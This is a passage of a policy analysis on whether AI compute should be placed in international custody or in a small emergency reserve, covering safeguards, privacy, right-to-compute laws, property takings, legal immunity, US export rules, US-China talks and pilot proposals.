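A single error by the custodian could also affect everyone. If its experts wrongly approved a model, every member would be using that model, and if they wrongly rejected a promising line of research, nobody else would have the compute to pursue it. Outsiders would have trouble finding the mistake because there would be no other companies' models for comparison, as there were when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Fable 5.

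This argument does not settle the matter, because having several developers reduces some risks and increases others. Suppose any developer, including a single custodian, has a 10% chance of overlooking a serious flaw in a certain kind of model. If five developers work separately and share what they find, the chance that all five overlook it is one in 100,000. But if one careless release is enough to cause a disaster, and each developer has a 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 41%, compared with 10% for the custodian. Real developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool, so their errors would not be independent and both gaps would be smaller. People who mainly expect ordinary, correctable mistakes should therefore want several developers, but the fear of a single irreversible mistake is a reason to want fewer.

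Supporters of custody can also argue that power is already concentrated in a few American companies and in a government that can restrict their models overnight. This is a fair criticism of the current arrangement, but those companies compete, and courts and legislatures can overrule officials. Nobody could overrule a custodian set above national governments unless the treaty created a body to do so.

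### How far safeguards would help

Spreading the bank across several countries would prevent any one host from seizing all of it, but would do little to protect against someone taking control of headquarters if the same managers ran every site. Sites with separate directors and research teams could repeat each other's safety tests, which would restore some of the rivalry lost by placing computing capacity in shared custody. This arrangement would also cost more, and each site might begin to favour its host country.

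Divided keys would make it harder for a few people to misuse the machines, because they would need the agreement of most governments holding keys. The keys protect against a reckless start, but they would also let a few governments delay a harmless project for years. The Multi-Sovereign strategy adds a remote off-switch that about 30% of members could use. If each state had one vote, that would take 30 of 100 members. If votes were allocated by share of compute, the United States could switch off a cluster alone, while China, with 15%, could not.

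A narrow mandate would list what the agency may do and forbid the rest. It might let the agency supervise training runs above a certain size, but not sell AI services or use its own models for anything except safety research. However, lowering the size threshold would expand the agency's work without any change to the treaty. Members could require a new vote on each reduction, which would usefully slow the agency down.

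The coal and steel treaty is a precedent for expiry dates. It had a term of 50 years and lapsed in July 2002, by which time the European Union had taken over its work. Fifty years would be far too long for AI, and ten might be too long. A custodian's treaty could lapse after five years unless the members renewed it, so its managers would have to make the case for it again.

However, ending custody would be much harder than ending a coal treaty. The chips members had handed over would be nearly worthless after five years, and their best researchers would have moved to the agency. Expiry would restore a country's own capacity only if it received newer machines, copies of the models, or both. Governments might also prepare secretly for the treaty's end, restarting the race a year or two early.

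These safeguards make it harder to capture the agency or misuse its power, but they would not stop honest experts who all believe the same wrong thing. Only separate teams with enough compute to test a rival idea would help with that, and each team the members added would make the arrangement less like a single custodian.

### Whether the objection touches a reserve

The argument from power hardly applies to a small reserve. A reserve bought with the fuel bank's budget would hold roughly 0.03% of the world's compute, too little for a government that captured it to dominate anything. That government could still harm an applicant such as a health ministry by refusing it, because applicants qualify only when they have nowhere else to go. Members could address this with a fair appeals process, which wouldn't require a system of divided keys.

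If the reserve kept a single open model for everyone, a serious fault in that model could still affect many users. Keeping two or three from different developers would reduce the risk cheaply.

Groups of countries could set up several reserves of chips, which is close to what Pakistan's minister asked for in Geneva. A country that distrusted one reserve could then apply to another, as countries already can with the uranium reserves.

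A successful reserve might grow, and members who joined for emergency cover could end up in something closer to a custodian. The founding agreement could prevent this by capping the reserve at 1% of world compute and requiring every member's consent to raise the cap. On Stanford HAI's estimate, 1% would be 171,000 H100-equivalents, which is far more than a few hospitals and ministries would need.

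## What would it mean for privacy and other civil liberties?

A cap on the size of a reserve would protect individuals as well as states. As long as 99% of the world's compute stays outside it, a researcher who dislikes the reserve's rules can rent chips elsewhere. Under international custody, she would have nowhere else to train a frontier model, and anyone using one would have to send their questions to the custodian's machines.

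### What the operator would learn

Sastry and colleagues warn that people now use computing in almost every part of their lives, including politics and health, so monitoring it can expose private matters. If a group of journalists rented chips to search a leaked archive of a ministry's emails, the operator would learn the group's name, its stated purpose and the week it started a large job, even without reading the emails. A ministry official who saw those records could guess that the journalists had the leaked emails.

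Cloud companies already hold records like these, and courts can order the companies to hand them over. An international operator would gather records about users from many countries in one place, run by staff from governments that spy on one another. Sastry and colleagues also worry about commercial secrets. AI companies increasingly hide how much compute they use for their main models, because a rival could use the figure to work out what it would cost to catch up. A leak would hurt the company and might speed up the race that custody is meant to slow down.

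Their main remedy is to collect less information. Identity checks could apply only to customers who directly buy very large amounts of compute. The operator could rely on chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are connected, without looking at code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version in which a cloud company keeps a running total of each customer's compute use and raises a warning as the total approaches a legal limit. But identity checks can also cover a customer's owners, key staff and purpose, which the journalists would want to hide.

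A better solution would tell the operator only whether a job followed the rules. Sastry and colleagues suggest that new hardware might one day send a regulator a single yes-or-no answer. Arms-control researchers have developed similar "information barriers" for checking nuclear warheads without revealing their design. For AI, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no such method is yet good enough for governments to rely on. Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that monitoring workloads internationally would probably be unacceptably intrusive with the techniques then available. Privacy-preserving checks are therefore reasonable for counting chip-hours, but not yet for finding out what a suspicious job is doing.

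The privacy risk is tolerable for a reserve, because its borrowers are public services that choose to apply and can limit what they put on its machines. A custodian would receive the questions that people worldwide ask frontier models, including questions about their illnesses, legal troubles or how to organise a strike. AI companies hold such data now, but a user who distrusts one company can switch to another. The custodian's founders could forbid it to keep users' questions, but it would need those records to investigate misuse, as Anthropic does now.

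### The right to compute

Custody would also require banning or capping large private clusters, and some American legislators want to make such restrictions harder to impose. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any limit on privately owning computing resources or using them lawfully to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

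Montana's legislators based the right to compute on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. They defined computing resources broadly enough to cover sensors, encryption programs and perhaps slide rules. Their examples of compelling government interests include preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisance from data centres. An earlier draft required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to retake control from an AI system. The legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, but Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* still describes it as part of the law.

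The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, argues that lawful computing extends rights people already have, so the government should have to justify any restriction. The State Policy Network, which supports similar groups across the country, says that governments have made people seek permission for lawful computing, and that rules meant to stop misbehaviour burden small businesses using ordinary software. Sastry and colleagues take a similar economic concern seriously, because digital technology has contributed so much to growth partly by letting people build things without asking first. Critics of right-to-compute laws focus on who benefits from them. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* points out that the laws make AI harder for states and cities to regulate while large companies race to build data centres.

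Bills in other states have made less progress. New Hampshire's bill also cites a right to privacy, according to the text in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes*. The state's House passed it unanimously, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), but legislators then sent it for further study and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). LexisNexis had earlier reported a proposal to add the right to compute to New Hampshire's constitution. An Ohio committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but in August the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page still showed no House passage.

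Most data-centre legislation deals with issues other than privacy and civil liberties. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted almost 400 new American bills in 12 months. About 11% of the bills in the 2026 legislatures offered new or larger incentives to developers, down from 32% in his previous survey. He attributes the change to worries about the environment and quality of life, and to a wider backlash against AI.

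Montana's law could not stop international custody, because it binds only state and local government and a treaty ratified by the United States would override it. But a treaty cannot override the federal Constitution, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), so opponents would look for a similar right in the Constitution.

If a court did apply Montana's test to custody, preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest. The government would find it harder to show that custody was narrowly tailored, because MIRI's draft includes a milder option in which owners keep running their chips under supervision. It would have to show that supervision was not enough. A reserve would pass easily because it doesn't restrict anyone's computers.

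### Freedom to publish

If model weights had to stay in custody, a university that trained a frontier model could not publish them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is harder to argue that weights are protected, since nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code, but researchers do study and modify them.

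Custody might also threaten the freedom to publish scientific research. If a paper explained how to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, people could stay below the limit while training models that had previously needed the custodian's permission. The custodian would therefore have a strong motive to suppress the paper.

There is a nuclear precedent for censoring technical information. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Efficient AI training methods have far more peaceful uses than bomb designs, so censoring them would affect many more people and be harder to justify.

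### Who would need permission

Sastry and colleagues would limit the damage by leaving consumer hardware, non-AI chips and small-scale AI computing out of the controls. They say a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million to rent, beyond any individual, university laboratory or start-up. If an H100 runs at 30% utilisation and rents for about $5.60 an hour, as they assume, the cost is closer to $520 million. Whether this is beyond any start-up depends on the definition, since xAI was only about two years old when it passed 10^26 FLOP with Grok 3, but very few people could afford such a run.

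This protection lasts only as long as the limit stays high. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for an expert panel to revise the limit regularly as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in training costs every two years. Cheaper chips account for roughly a factor of two of that, so a limit tied to a fixed level of ability would have to fall about fivefold every two years.

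| Years after the start | Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the limit | Who could probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $520 million | The largest AI companies |
| 2 | 2 × 10^25 | $52 million | Well-funded start-ups |
| 4 | 4 × 10^24 | $5.2 million | Smaller companies, groups of universities |
| 6 | 8 × 10^23 | $520,000 | A single laboratory with a good grant |

After two years the limit would cover a run the size of GPT-4's, and after six it would affect ordinary academic research. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set an even lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for reporting models trained mainly on biological data. That order required only a report, whereas a custodian would require permission.

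Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to change the limit quickly, citing the European Commission's power to update thresholds without a full vote of the European Parliament. That would help regulators keep up with the technology, but an administrative decision could then take away a laboratory's freedom to train a model. Sastry and colleagues propose reviewing controls at least once a year, with public reports and access to the courts, and loosening any that have become too strict. If the limit rose over time, as Belfield expects, it would affect almost no one.

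Even a high limit on training would not protect the privacy of people who only use frontier models, because the custodian would still receive their questions. The exemption for consumer hardware might not last. If developers learned to train dangerous models on large numbers of linked gaming chips, the custodian would have to accept the gap or start regulating home computers.

### Taking or moving the chips

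A reserve would buy its chips from willing sellers, but custody would start with machines that private companies already own, mostly in the United States. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, the Supreme Court held that this requirement covers movable goods as well as land. It would presumably cover chips too.

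The president would probably need Congress to pass a law first. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised it.

Companies would have a weaker claim to compensation if they kept their chips and lost only some uses of them. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the owner's financial loss and reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule, and owners often lose. A cap on training runs would probably fall under this test. A rule making a company ship its chips to a declared site, as MIRI's draft might, is harder to classify. The company would still own the chips but could no longer choose where to keep them, and its old building might become almost worthless.

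American courts usually award owners the market value of their property, not the profits they hoped to earn from it. Half of the world capacity in Stanford HAI's estimate would still cost about $280 billion at the Los Lunas price for a new site, almost 1,900 times the fuel bank's budget. Older chips would be cheaper, and a ban on large training runs would lower their price further, so the companies would demand the pre-ban value. If members shared the bill, countries with hardly any chips would be paying some of the richest companies in the world.

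A company that could no longer remove its own model from the facility might also have a claim, because the Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Courts would find the weights harder to value, since few owners ever sell the weights of a frontier model and there is no market price to use.

Al Ramiah and colleagues list the seizure of illicit chips among their enforcement measures. Governments don't normally pay for contraband, but many of these chips would have been legal when their owners bought them. A fair treaty would give those owners time to hand over the chips for payment before anyone confiscated them.

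The United States has taken over a whole class of material before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government became the owner of all fissionable material in the country and promised to compensate any private owners. The takeover cost very little because the government's wartime bomb project had made nearly all of the material. Congress allowed private ownership again in 1964.

### Suing an international body

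If the US government took a company's chips, the company could sue. A researcher wrongly refused access by an international facility would find that harder, because international organisations are largely immune from lawsuits in national courts. This immunity protects an organisation from a host country that might use its judges to control it, but it can also leave people with no court to hear their claims.

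The leading European case is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two British computer specialists had worked for more than a decade at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, on contracts with outside firms. When the work ended, they sued the agency in Germany, claiming that German law had made them its employees. The German courts ruled that the agency was immune from suit, so the men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court.

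The men lost. The judges held that an important factor was whether they had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They did, because they could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board for staff disputes or sued the firms that had supplied them to the agency.

If a compute facility in Germany refused a Munich researcher because its staff had confused her with someone else, she would have a stronger argument than Waite and Kennedy, because a board that hears only staff disputes could not hear her complaint. But the right to a court covers only disputes over rights that national law at least arguably recognises. If the founding treaty says that the facility "may" grant access, she might have no such right. The lack of an alternative does not always defeat immunity, either. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human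 Rights upheld the UN's immunity over its peacekeeping in Bosnia even though the victims' families had no other way to sue it. A custodian that the Security Council had created to protect world peace would probably rely on that decision.

American law takes a different approach. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian fishermen and farmers sued a World Bank affiliate that had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station, which they said had polluted their air, land and water. The Supreme Court held that the general American statute on international organisations gives them the same immunity that foreign governments have today. They can therefore be sued over their commercial activities, as foreign governments can, unless their own treaties give them greater protection. The fishermen and farmers still lost, because lower courts found that their case was essentially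 about conduct in India.

A researcher in Boston could use *Jam* most easily to sue a reserve that rented out spare chips, because renting out computers is an ordinary business. A custodian that refused her permission to train a model would have more power over her but would be harder to sue, because it would be acting more like a regulator and would have a better claim to immunity. If it made the decision at a site abroad, her case might also fail for the same reason as the villagers' did.

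The founders of a compute bank could let users sue their own governments for compensation. Under the 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company can seek compensation from the United States if an international inspector's actions amount to taking its property. A similar law for AI could cover lost trade secrets and perhaps wrongful refusals of computing time, though it would not give users the time they were refused.

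A user challenging a compute bank's decision would need a reviewer inside the system, and UN sanctions provide a model. The Security Council used to freeze the assets of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda without giving them an independent hearing. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU measure that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because he had had no chance to defend himself. The Council created an independent ombudsperson the following year. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the removal takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee opposes it or one member refers the case to the Council.

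A compute body could adopt the same rule with a shorter deadline. Under a reserve, the researcher could keep working on chips rented elsewhere while her case was reviewed. Under custody, her project would have to wait, and someone else might finish the work before she won.

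## Would the United States, China and the AI companies agree?

Neither the United States nor China did anything in late 2026 to suggest that it would hand its frontier chips to an international body. A small reserve would require far less of them, and neither would have much reason to oppose it. But the reserve's founders would have to buy most of their chips under American export rules, which became stricter that November.

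### What each side would give up

| Party | Gives up under a reserve | Gains under a reserve | Gives up under custody | Gains under custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Some of its power to cut customers off | Foreign buyers with less reason to fear American suppliers | Control of almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute | Assurance that China is not secretly training dangerous models |
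| China | Very little | Goodwill in countries short of compute | Secrecy about its clusters, and its hope of overtaking | More compute and access to the best models |
| AI developers | Possibly copies of their models | Customers who worry less about losing service | The right to decide when to train and what to release | Relief from the race and from the cost of clusters |
| Cloud companies | Nothing much | Perhaps a tenant | Their most valuable data centres | Compensation |
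| Chipmakers | Nothing | One more customer | Private buyers for their best chips | A single large buyer, which could push prices down |

The United States would lose heavily under custody. If a custodian shared out computing time by population alone, the US share would fall from almost three-quarters to about 4%, while China's would rise from 10% or 15% to about 17%. Shares under the Multi-Sovereign strategy would also depend on need, but that would do little to help the United States, which has the most data centres.

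In theory, China would benefit from this bargain, but its leaders may not want it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to let inspectors into its data centres in return for a share of the American lead. Stalin rejected a similar offer in 1946, when the Soviet Union was building its own atomic bomb.

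Some heads of AI companies have spoken favourably of international control. According to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), Sam Altman of OpenAI has pointed to the IAEA as a possible model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said a "CERN for AI" would be the best path for the last few years of work on artificial general intelligence. Neither remark commits a company to anything, and both men would find it much harder to tell their investors that an international body would decide when they could train their next model.

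The companies that own the data centres would want to be paid. Half the world's capacity would cost about $280 billion, and it seems very unlikely that Congress would fund the US share or that poorer members would pay theirs.

A small reserve would hold too little compute for anyone's lead to depend on it. The United States would lose some leverage, because an order like the June suspension of Fable 5 would do less damage to customers who had an alternative. But those customers would also have less reason to look for a Chinese supplier.

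### American rules on compute abroad

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's export-control office, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The founders of a compute bank would therefore have to persuade more than one department.

A compute bank would now be harder to set up in some countries. Chip imports need a licence in five, including Indonesia and Brazil, and *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. An international body would not qualify for the exception that American companies get in the first five, but it could choose another host country.

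The limit of about 760 H100s for Chinese companies applies anywhere in the world, so a compute bank could not avoid it. The limit also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a bank divided 4,500 chips equally among 100 members, each would get 45, and companies from 17 of the listed countries could together exceed the limit by using their full shares. The restriction refers to companies, so it might not cover a health ministry, but the bank's founders would want written confirmation of that.

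The limit also applies to chips after they are sold. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts providing the restricted access needs American authorisation for machines it already has. Exporters are also expected to keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the operator doesn't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping, which limits the privacy a bank could promise its users.

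The department has scrapped a Biden-era rule that, among other things, controlled exports of model weights. This looks helpful, but officials had never enforced that rule. They restricted Fable 5 with a letter to a single company, and could presumably do so again.

The day after the new rule took effect, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American technology companies that build AI data centres in other countries. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials. His stated reason was that China would take the data centres. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) reports that he gave no evidence that a blanket ban would stop Chinese firms from getting access to chips.

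The threat may not be carried out. Congress has the power to tax, and the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, though the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. The companies would also have strong reasons to resist. Some governments require their citizens' data to stay in the country, so American firms could lose those customers, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out. Building everything in the United States would not be easy either, because voters backed limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November.

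A tax would not directly affect a bank that owned its building, but it would rule out the quickest way to start a bank, which is to rent space in a site that an American cloud company builds in a neutral country.

Custody faces a more basic obstacle in Washington. In June Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies can voluntarily share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, nothing in the order may be read as authorising compulsory licences or approval before release. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. His administration is unlikely to make companies seek an international body's permission when it will not make them seek permission from US officials.

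### The talks with China

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the next round would take place in November. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and said that both leaders had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

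Even a modest goal like an incident channel would take a good deal of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other, and probably appoint technical staff to do it. A custodian would need all of this too, so the channel could be useful practice.

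Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The clearest result came the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but it comes from a news aggregator and does not explain what the guardrails are. Neither government appears to have published results from a separate round of the dialogue that month.

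The human-involvement pledge concerns how armed forces use AI and does not change who owns or supervises chips. In Shenzhen, Xi said he wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

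China's stated position is more favourable to an international facility than Washington's. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But China risks little by supporting the UN while Washington opposes global rules, and doing so is a much smaller step than offering to put Chinese clusters under UN supervision. Beijing has also opposed the new chip rule and threatened countermeasures.

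Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. Washington's decision in November to issue its chip rule only days before the summit supported both views.

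### If a state cheats or stays out

A reserve can switch off borrowed chips that a member misuses and refuse that member's next loan. A state that never joins does no harm. Under custody, though, one country with a large secret cluster could restart the race, so the others would need a way to stop it.

Wasil, who worked with colleagues on case studies of earlier security agreements, draws lessons from Iran, Syria and Russia. The IAEA inspects and reports, but it can't punish anyone, and governments decide what to do. After it reported Iran's secret nuclear programme to the UN Security Council, sanctions helped bring Iran to the negotiating table. In 2015, 13 years after the programme was discovered, Iran agreed to limit it and accept extensive inspections. A leading AI chip is typically used to train frontier models for less than a third of that time. The United States left the deal in 2018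 and reimposed its own sanctions.

Syria is a worse precedent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send inspectors to a member state at 12 hours' notice, much faster than most arms-control bodies can. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the ban on chemical weapons. But Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, took no tougher action. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW had not opened an official investigation when Wasil wrote that November.

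The United States and China both have vetoes on the Security Council, so neither could expect it to punish the other for breaking an AI treaty. Each would have to apply pressure itself, the United States by withholding chips and China by withholding minerals such as gallium and germanium. Those threats might keep both countries in a treaty, but they already use them in trade disputes, and a quarrel about tariffs could easily end an AI agreement.

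Wasil still thinks such treaties can be useful. He expects compliance to rise and fall with politics, so he thinks governments should use an agreement to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than try to delay advanced AI forever.

Iran's more recent history is less encouraging for the idea. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* in June 2025, while the country was being bombed. He supports an "IAEA for AI" and thinks compute should be easier to monitor than nuclear material, because the chip supply chain depends on so few companies. But he points out that war broke out even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran.

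He calls part of the difficulty a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but they could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. In AI, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the thousandth. They might also miss that a company had turned off a safety feature because it was slowing research.

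"Breakout time" is the arms-control term for the time between deciding to build a bomb and having one. The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran's at about a year, which left other governments time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI might take months and others only seconds.

A state that withdrew from international custody and seized a large cluster, but no model, would need months to train one. If it had also copied the weights of a frontier model, it could probably start using that model within days. A custodian that wanted time to respond would therefore have to guard the weights even more carefully than the chips.

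Force has not solved the problem in Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in almost two decades, and Israel and the United States attacked soon afterwards. Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* says Iran accused the agency's director general of partiality. Iran then passed a law barring the inspectors. In September, Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) reported that inspectors had not entered any of the country's nuclear facilities since the war began, so nobody had independently assessed the damage.

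Early in 2026, the agency still had no access to the damaged enrichment sites. It could see activity at two of them but could not confirm what the activity was for, according to PBS. The United States and Israel carried out more strikes between February and April. In June, American leaders said that Iran had agreed to let inspectors back, but Iran's foreign ministry denied it, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran.

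MIRI's draft agreement would allow force as a last resort, and the Iranian case shows the risks of using it. Missiles could destroy a secret cluster, but copies of the model weights might survive elsewhere, and the country would have strong reason to expel the people looking for them. Other governments might also become less willing to admit inspectors whose report could be followed by an attack.

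Chip suppliers have milder tools to use against smaller countries. Under its November rule, the Commerce Department can respond to a country that tolerates evasion by imposing import restrictions or adding companies to a trade blacklist. A custodian backed by the main chip-making countries could take similar steps against a hold-out country. Chip smuggling into China suggests that such steps would slow a determined government but not stop it.

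### A pilot reserve

A few governments could test a back-up reserve without waiting for the United States or China. A reserve of about 700 H100s would stay below the American limit even if every user came from a listed country, provided it did not share work with another site. Buying the chips would cost around $23 million. At the Los Lunas rate, running them would cost about $5 million a year, including the purchase price spread over their life. The cost per chip would be higher at a small site, so $10 million a year is a safer guess.

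The Nuclear Threat Initiative originally pledged $50 million to the fuel bank, which would pay for five years of this. As with the fuel bank, the donors could be a charity and several governments. To start, they would need a host outside the countries where chip imports now require a licence, and a written assurance from Washington that emergency public services will not count towards the limit. They could ask for that assurance early, because the Commerce Department is taking comments on its rule until 19 January 2027.

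The pilot's most useful early work would be a drill in which one member's hospital service moved its model to the reserve for a week and then back. The donors would find out how long the transfer takes and what goes wrong. A drill would not show whether the United States would interfere with the reserve in a real dispute. If such drills went well, the donors could raise the budget to the fuel bank's $150 million.

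### A partnership of middle powers

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues proposes that middle powers wanting their own frontier model pool their money in a joint laboratory. Because the members would hold the model's weights, no outside government could take it away, a security that a reserve of chips could not guarantee.

A compute bank would cost far more than a nuclear fuel bank. The blueprint projects that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. Ten members sharing that equally would pay about $2 billion each, before electricity and salaries, and would face another large bill within a few years. Member governments would probably have to provide most of the money at first, because private investors can already back the leading American AI companies.

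The members would also need chips. President Macron offered in September to pool computing power, before the November licence rules, which now cover Brazil and the UAE. Those rules make Leicht's warning that such a coalition would have to withstand American pressure look stronger than it did in the summer.

A well-chosen coalition could apply some pressure of its own. The Netherlands and South Korea, for example, have companies that the chip supply chain cannot easily do without. It would make sense to bring in at least one of these countries before ordering anything. The members could then place a joint order for chips and secure a site with enough power. That way they would learn, before spending most of the money, whether Washington would let the project go ahead.

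This partnership could eventually support a reserve. If it set aside 1% of a $20.6 billion cluster for emergencies, that share would have cost about $206 million, more than the whole fuel bank. However, the partnership would not slow the race between the United States and China, and might speed it up by adding a third group capable of training frontier models.

### Building compute among democracies

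Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment instead want democracies to build far more AI data centres among themselves and stay ahead of authoritarian states. Their approach requires no new international custodian and no agreement with China.

A large site would cost tens of billions of dollars, and companies would presumably pay most of that. Governments could begin by speeding up permits and power connections, because delays are expensive. The US Senate passed a bill with a similar aim on 19 November, but it covers only projects in the US.

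Trump's threatened tax would hurt this plan more than any of the others. An American company that built data centres in Italy or Australia would be doing what the Carnegie paper recommends, but Trump wants to penalise companies for doing that. Allied governments could pay their own companies to build instead, but those companies would start far behind the American ones.

Even if the data centres were built, they would not fully protect the host countries from being cut off. A data centre in Milan that runs a closed American model still needs the US government to allow access to the model, as the order on Fable 5 showed. The plan is therefore better at adding capacity than at guaranteeing access to it.

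The Carnegie plan deals more directly than any compute bank with the risk that an authoritarian state reaches the most powerful systems first, but it increases the risk that everybody moves too fast. Its appeal depends mostly on which risk seems worse.

### A small step that needs both superpowers

Custody would need a treaty between the United States and China, and neither is close to signing one. They could start much smaller, with a neutral cluster of the kind Shavit has proposed for checking claims about training runs. The two governments would own it jointly, and their companies would keep all their chips.

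Repeating 0.5 per cent of the work of a 100,000-chip cluster would take about 500 chips, costing around $17 million. The two governments could easily afford to split this. Guards, secure buildings and experts would probably cost more than the chips.

The technical staff behind the new incident channel could begin by agreeing on a test that reveals no secrets, such as re-running a short stretch of training on an open model that both sides already have. There would be little point in discussing custody unless they agreed on the result. Once they did, they might move on to a closed model, with each government watching the other's engineers.
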